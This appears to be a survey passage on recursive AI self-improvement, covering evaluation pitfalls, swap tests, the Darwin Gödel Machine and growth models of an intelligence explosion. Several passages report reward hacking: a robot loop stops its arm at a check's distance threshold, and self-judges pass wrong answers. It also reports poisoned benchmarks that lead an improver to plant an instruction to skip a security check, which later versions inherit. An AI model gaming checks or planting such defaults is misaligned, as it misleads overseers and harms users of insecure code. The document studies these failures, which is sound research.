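In one self-play experiment, a model's own judge passed 72% of the model's answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy measured against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. Using a different model as the grader is therefore not enough to make λ zero. Researchers have to compare the grader with something whose errors are unrelated, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or experts whose agreement they have measured.

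Automatic checks can fail too. A robotics loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted only changes that passed several tests, but the robot never completed the target task. One check counted an object as reached when the arm came within a certain distance of it, and the system learned to stop the arm at exactly that distance.

A test also can't detect harm that it doesn't measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put misleading tasks into a loop's benchmark. In response, the improver added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

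### A better improver or an easier start

Suppose the tasks are new, the grader is sound and a loop gains 10 points in its first round and 80 in its second. It's tempting to conclude that the improver got much better, but the first round also changed the system that the improver had to work on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver at all gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B:

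| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | **0.1** | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | **0.8** |

A single run shows only the cells in bold, so the later improver seems better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. Matching starting scores doesn't prevent this mistake, because A and B have the same score. A better improver can also look worse, because it may gain less from a system close to its ceiling than a worse improver gained earlier.

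Repeating the run doesn't solve the problem if each system is always paired with the same improver, because every repeat tests the same two pairings. The swap test adds a third. Researchers save a copy of system A, give it to both improvers with the same budget, and audit what each produces. In this example, both improvers would produce a gain of 0.1.

Many papers instead compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays frozen. This tests whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison can't isolate how good the improver is at any one point. A run might do better because an early lucky change produced a system that is easy to improve.

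Researchers also have to choose what to measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends measuring the gain over the shared starting system, and warns against dividing a final score by the number of rounds and calling the result a rate of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts a successor as a better improver if it achieves a comparable gain with less work. This is useful when scores are near the maximum, because they can't differ much but the work required can still fall.

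Swapping improvers is easy when the improver is separate code. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that it's harder when the improver's knowledge is in its weights, because restoring the earlier weights can also change the system being improved. A language model that helps train its own successor presents this problem. One way around it is to have the older and newer models improve the same third system. Anthropic's test of how much successive Claude models could speed up one small training program has roughly this form, though it covers one narrow skill, and people also helped improve the later models.

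### What published studies test

To find out how often researchers run the right tests, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. In 114 of these papers, researchers had built a loop and reported how it did, and 90 called their own loop RSI. These are the results for the 90:

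| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison that gives another method the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more audited reruns of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

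The number in the last row is low even though 23 of the 26 studies that claim a better improver compare it with something. The new method came out ahead in 22 of those 23. But seven studies compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison, often with a different method, and three used the same starting point without saying that the budgets were equal.

Even the four that qualify give mixed support. The oldest, STOP, found that its improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In another, MASS, one model acts as the agent, the judge and the optimiser. Gains appeared under AI judges, but scores stayed flat on two benchmarks graded by running the code.

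An AI assistant did most of the coding for the census and made many mistakes. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of their 177 disagreements. In the corrected sample, only 45% of the RSI studies tested on unused tasks and 14% audited reruns, so the 60% figure is probably too high. The count of swap tests is more reliable because an independent coder checked all the studies that claim a better improver.

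The search also missed papers that study similar loops under other names. For comparison, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most from outside the search. Eight of the 20 claim to produce a better improver, and only STOP ran a swap test with matched budgets.

Most papers that report successful self-improvement haven't tested whether the process improved, so the number of such papers is weaker evidence than it looks. An untested claim may still be true. Rerunning a loop that trains models can be very expensive, and some loops that haven't been rerun may work every time.

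### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known systems of this kind. Its name refers to a theoretical machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests changes on coding benchmarks instead.

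The system started with a simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examined logs of its own failures and rewrote part of its code, and the new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. Over time the agents gained better editing tools and began making several attempts at a task and picking the best, while the language model stayed the same.

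The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Some of this gain may be luck, because the same tasks also guided the search. If an agent solves 20% of tasks in the long run, its score on a 60-task test has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The luckiest of 81 such agents would score about 13 points too high, or probably less, since the agents all took the same test. Luck therefore can't explain the whole 30-point rise. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search and 16.5 points on the full set.

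Better evidence comes from tests that the search never used. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. When the team replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. These results are good evidence that the search produced better agents.

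*The Darwin Gödel Machine* did not directly test whether its system became better at improving. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, wrote in the paper that higher coding scores mean "it has also gotten better at improving itself". The paper treats this as a key assumption because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. It also reports that a version in which the original agent made all the changes improved early on but soon levelled off. However, this version and the full system were modifying different agents, so the comparison does not isolate skill at improving. A swap test would have given the original agent and the best evolved one the same agent to improve.

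Later work gives reasons to doubt the assumption. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite evidence that a coding agent's score can be a poor guide to its descendants' performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which for this reason guides its search by the performance of whole family lines. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine had almost no advantage as improvers when the team moved them to another field.

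The original design also limited what could improve, because a fixed procedure written by people decided what each agent should change next. *Hyperagents* made this procedure editable. Agents evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards then did well at a new task, producing agents that grade mathematics solutions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't count this as a swap test, because the experiment moved the part that solves tasks along with the improver. But the version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November, after their search closed, reports a further experiment in which the transferred improver accounted for nearly all of the benefit. This result is much better evidence that a loop can improve an improver, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

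### Two swap tests

Engineers at Weco AI ran a swap test on AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent. The agent is a program that searches for better solutions to problems such as training a model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the 99 proposals in one eight-day run were accepted, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778.

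The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of real gains by itself. A loop with 99 useless proposals would accept seven or more of them about 11% of the time. Two further runs accepted two and four changes, so the three runs averaged 4.3, almost exactly what useless proposals would give. A loop that makes real gains may also accept few changes, because one big improvement is hard to beat. Some of the rise in the score may also come from the agent's patch to a faulty scoring script, which had been marking every test case as failed whenever one failed.

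Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. It matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years, including on a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks. So the agent did improve. But in the main run, the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites, including those of each new agent.

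The swap test gave an evolved agent the job of improver. The evolved improver and the engineers' improver each ran the loop three times for 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved improver and 0.782 for the engineers'. The evolved improver got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers', but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With three runs on each side, they could have detected only a very large difference. They would have needed about 17 runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs.

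Tan and colleagues got a clearer result with MetaRSI. Their system improves a mid-sized open model by generating training data, editing the surrounding software and adjusting the weights. A scheduler decides the order of these steps, and another agent revises the scheduler's instructions after each full round. After the first round, the team made two copies of the improved system. With the same budget, the original improver raised one copy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2.

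This design rules out an easier starting point as the explanation. The advantage appeared on all four benchmarks, with scores averaged over five runs, but it was small. It amounted to two of 60 contest problems and fewer than three of 100 science questions. The test also covers only one starting system and only tasks that a program can grade. The agent at the top of the hierarchy, which revises the scheduler, never changes.

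Tan and colleagues continued both versions for five rounds. The total gain reached 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 points without. They describe the gains as compounding, but the gain per round fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth with revisions, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without. These later rounds can't show whether the revised improver was still getting better, because the two systems had already diverged and the rounds were no longer swap tests. The improver may have kept getting better, but too slowly to make up for the easy gains running out.

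## Modelling whether self-improvement would accelerate

A system can get better at research while its progress slows, because the easiest improvements run out first. An intelligence explosion requires the gain in research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty. Economists have long studied these two effects in ordinary research, and several have adapted their growth models to AI. In these models, whether an explosion happens depends on a few numbers that researchers can at least partly estimate from data.

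### The growth equation

Most of these models start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result. Let R be research effort. Then

> growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

δ only sets the scale. λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

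If AI does the research instead, doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. All the doublings together, however many there are, take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. With β at 1.0, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. (The forecasters behind *AI 2027* assumed a 10% reduction directly. Here the reduction follows from λ and β.) These are the total times, measured in lengths of the first doubling:

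| λ = 0.8 and | 2 doublings | 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| β = 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| β = 1.0 | 2.1 | 20 | 101 |

If the first doubling takes eight months, the top and bottom rows differ by only about two months after two doublings, so an explosion and a slowdown can look much the same for the first year.

The infinity is an artefact of applying one equation at every scale. About 86 doublings would reduce a training run of 10²⁶ operations to a single operation, so A can't keep doubling for ever, and the equation fails well before that limit. If the first doubling takes eight months, the 21st takes about two weeks and the 41st less than a day, but developers need longer than that to train and test a large model. New data centres take years to build and need funding. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to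 bend the curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite. If λ exceeds β, progress should still speed up for a while, but how far it gets depends on limits that the equation leaves out.

### Estimates from past research

History gives information about λ and β because software efficiency and research effort have both grown fairly steadily. For A to grow at a constant rate, the boost from extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so

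> λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Researchers call this ratio the returns to software research, or r. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r for the research group Forethought in 2025, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed with an estimate for computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had used computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for several fields with Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these results and adds another:

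| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

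Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill concluded that a software explosion was hard to rule out, and that their measures of inputs and outputs were very imperfect.

Growth in efficiency is the most disputed input. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for all of a company's methods together. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.83 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 1 when it grows 3-fold, and 2.1 when it grows 10-fold.

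Effort is hard to measure too. Most estimates count a company's whole staff, including salespeople, and companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI systems that do research. That amount is no longer negligible. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even perfect historical data on steady growth can show only whether progress would accelerate, not how sharply. An r of 1.33 fits λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, but it fits λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3 equally well. With the second pair, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and the infinity comes after 15 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7 times.

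### When experiments need computers

So far R has depended only on the number of researchers, but AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, the σ in Thomas Kwa's calculation, which here measures how easily labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. The table shows how much research output rises when AI labour grows but computing power for experiments stays the same, if the two start with equal weight:

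| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Once effort approaches that ceiling, more efficient software no longer adds effort, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a lasting explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. They find this fairly implausible because even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion if β were negative.

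At σ = 1, computing power reduces the effect of labour but does not cap it. Redwood Research's formula for software progress takes this form, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour, so progress would accelerate only if β were below 0.55. The essay also describes labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, so a β of 0.6 could be above or below the threshold.

Even if compute limits how much AI labour can speed up software progress, the limit can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that if σ is about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so ten years of progress would take four months. People who find compute bottlenecks reassuring therefore need to show that σ is well below 1 or that AI labour won't grow very much.

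### How well can labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing power, they should have bought much more of it per employee. Their estimate from 27 yearly observations was 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when pay doubles relative to the price of computing.

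They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments get more expensive as the largest models grow, even while each calculation gets cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that AI labour can't replace experiments at all.

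An explosion is possible under one estimate and nearly ruled out under the other, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took the reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research computing as on training, and applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which makes it hard to estimate how companies respond when that number does change. They also had to fill in many of the wages from job postings and similar sources.

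In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, a commenter argued against a low σ on the grounds that the ratio of researchers to computing power has varied enormously over the years without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive for raw computing power but less so for near-frontier experiments, whose number has varied much less.

Training the final model can also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, each improvement would help only once developers had a bigger computer, and progress would stop soon after computers stopped getting bigger. However, developers may have found such improvements because they were building bigger computers, and AI researchers with fixed hardware might look for a different kind.

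### Research that AI can only partly do

Early calculations of r usually estimated what would happen after AI had automated all of AI research. Tadepalli instead models automation as it proceeds, and finds that both capability and efficiency must improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

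If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If AI can do half the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, even unlimited computing power would raise output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks and the workforce of AI researchers never grows. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, but it doesn't require AI to ever do every task.

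The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. Tadepalli estimates the capability return from the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli then removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from bigger training runs, which gives a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

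That 60% is probably too high. METR chose its tasks for testing models, so there is no reason to expect their lengths to match those of a laboratory's research projects. At 60% per doubling, the rise in the best horizon from about one hour to 12 between February 2025 and February 2026 would have automated 96% of the longer work. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's report, eight months later, that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work. If the other inputs keep their central values, the capability return is then about 1.4, which is still enough for self-improvement to accelerate.

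Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for experiments and training, which could turn some of these explosions into slowdowns.

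### How much must a better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. It requires

> returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. That gain must then double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, or raise effort by about 15% per point.

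Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 is also 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI multiplied researchers' output by four over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the poll on Mythos Preview, the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

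This is a fair reading of weak data, but the margin is small. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A fourfold gain, about 9% per point, would exceed that, but Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold gain, about 6% per point, would still fall short. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

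The result is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, because Anthropic was also adding staff and computers. A company's progress can accelerate for years while it grows, even if its self-improvement loop would fade once it stopped growing.

Passing the threshold might also speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training and data preparation each account for half of the cost of a model, and AI can improve only the training code. Better code then can't cut the total cost by more than half. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Or AI might rapidly get better at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, including much of AI research, while its usefulness in the rest of the economy grows slowly.

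There is also a financial loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the models further. In the model of self-improvement, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and a financial loop of 0.5 would together exceed 1. The financial loop is slower because it depends on building chip factories and power stations.

In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose". They list many bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to die out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

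### Recursive criticality

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The number is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by how much harder the improvement makes that research. Above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, while below 1 its effects die away. In the simple growth equation, the reproduction number is λ divided by β.

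Burtsev adds two features that the equation lacks. First, only part of the boost may reach the next model, because people have to review AI's ideas, test them and build them in. A company could therefore cross the threshold without any change in its AI, just by getting more of the AI's good ideas into the next model. Second, the boost arrives after a delay, which affects how fast small gains grow but not whether they grow. With a reproduction number of 4/3 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow by at most a third every six months, however many computers the company adds. Just above the threshold, the lead grows much more slowly and looks like ordinary progress.

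The model also assumes that each research approach has a limit, near which improvements become very hard to find. Burtsev set the timescale without feedback so that AGI arrives in 24 years, in line with surveys of experts, and then varied the strength of the feedback:

| Feedback strength | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
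| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

In the model, even feedback far below the threshold brings superintelligence forward by more than 20 years, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 matters less than the word "critical" suggests. The dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, placed AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on the scale, and says that direct estimates don't yet constrain the main parameters.

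The most useful extension is to model several companies that learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the pair has a combined number of 1.1. Measurements inside any one company could then miss that the industry as a whole is accelerating.

### A check against national statistics

If AI were about to transform the whole economy, national statistics should show early signs. The economist William Nordhaus developed six tests of this idea. In a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) wrote that the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. This is again the elasticity of substitution, but applied to the whole economy instead of a laboratory.

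One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up. Another is whether the share of income going to owners of capital, such as machines and software, is approaching 100%. The second depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and effective capital per worker quadruples. Capital's share rises to 57% if σ is 2, because machines readily replace workers, but falls to 14% if σ is 0.5, because labour becomes the scarce input. According to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth was slowing, and the tests together suggested that a singularity would not come before 2100.

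Nordhaus published the final version in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, so the tests need new data. The data available so far don't yet change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. Workers in the United States still receive more than half of national income.

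These figures are good evidence against the claim that an economic explosion is already under way, but poor evidence about a self-improvement loop inside AI companies, which employ very few people and could improve their software many times over before the effects reached national accounts. The date of 2100 deserves little weight, because extending slow trends can't reveal a process that starts slowly and then speeds up.

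### Measurements that would move the parameters

Most of these disagreements are about quantities that AI companies could measure:

| Quantity | Useful observation | Result that makes acceleration more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of new ideas (β) | Efficiency gains from teams whose staff and computers stay the same | Gains continue at nearly the same pace |
| Duplication (λ) | Discoveries by 100 agents and by 1,000 agents on the same problem | Ten times the agents find close to ten times as much |
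| Substitution (σ) | A trial that gives some teams more AI labour and others more computing power | Extra AI labour helps even without more computing power |
| Research effort per index point | A trial that gives some teams an older model and others a newer one | Each point adds 15% or more |
| Efficiency growth | Training and running costs for a fixed level of performance since 2024 | Costs fall faster than research effort grows |
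| Delay | The time from a discovery to its use in the next model | Weeks instead of months (makes any acceleration faster, not more likely) |

Researchers should measure efficiency growth first, since Tadepalli found that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. It is also among the easiest inputs to measure, because companies already know what their models cost to train and run. A trial of substitution between researchers and computing power would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, though their answers would have the same weaknesses as other productivity surveys. Swap tests on small loops can partly measure the gain from a better model.

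### Do the models assume their conclusion?

A sceptic can object that growth models assume what they are supposed to test. Setting R to grow in proportion to A assumes that AI already does all the research, and does it as well as people. If λ and β never change, A can only explode, grow exponentially or slow down for ever, so a spurt or S-curve is impossible. Nearly all the data also come from years when people did the research. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat AI and human effort as interchangeable so that they can use this history. If AI is good at tuning code but poor at finding new approaches, new ideas could become harder to find much faster for AI than they did for people.

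The objection is correct about the form of the equations, but the models are still informative because the form leaves open whether r is above or below 1. The estimate for chess was below 1. A model also shows which premise a person must reject to avoid its conclusion. Someone who accepts that r is 1.3 and that AI labour can replace experiments, but expects no acceleration, has to give a reason, such as a coming fall in r. Similarly, anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why σ isn't close to zero.

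The objection is stronger when a model can fit any outcome. In Burtsev's model, a slowdown means research has neared the limit of the current approach, and renewed acceleration means a breakthrough has moved the limit. Unless someone estimates the limit in advance, neither would count against the model. The growth equation is easier to test. Researchers could estimate λ, β and σ from data up to 2024, enter the actual growth of staff, computing power and AI labour since then, and compare the predicted and actual pace of progress in 2025 and 2026. The best test would be a case where a company's computing power stopped growing, because the models' predictions differ most about what would happen next.
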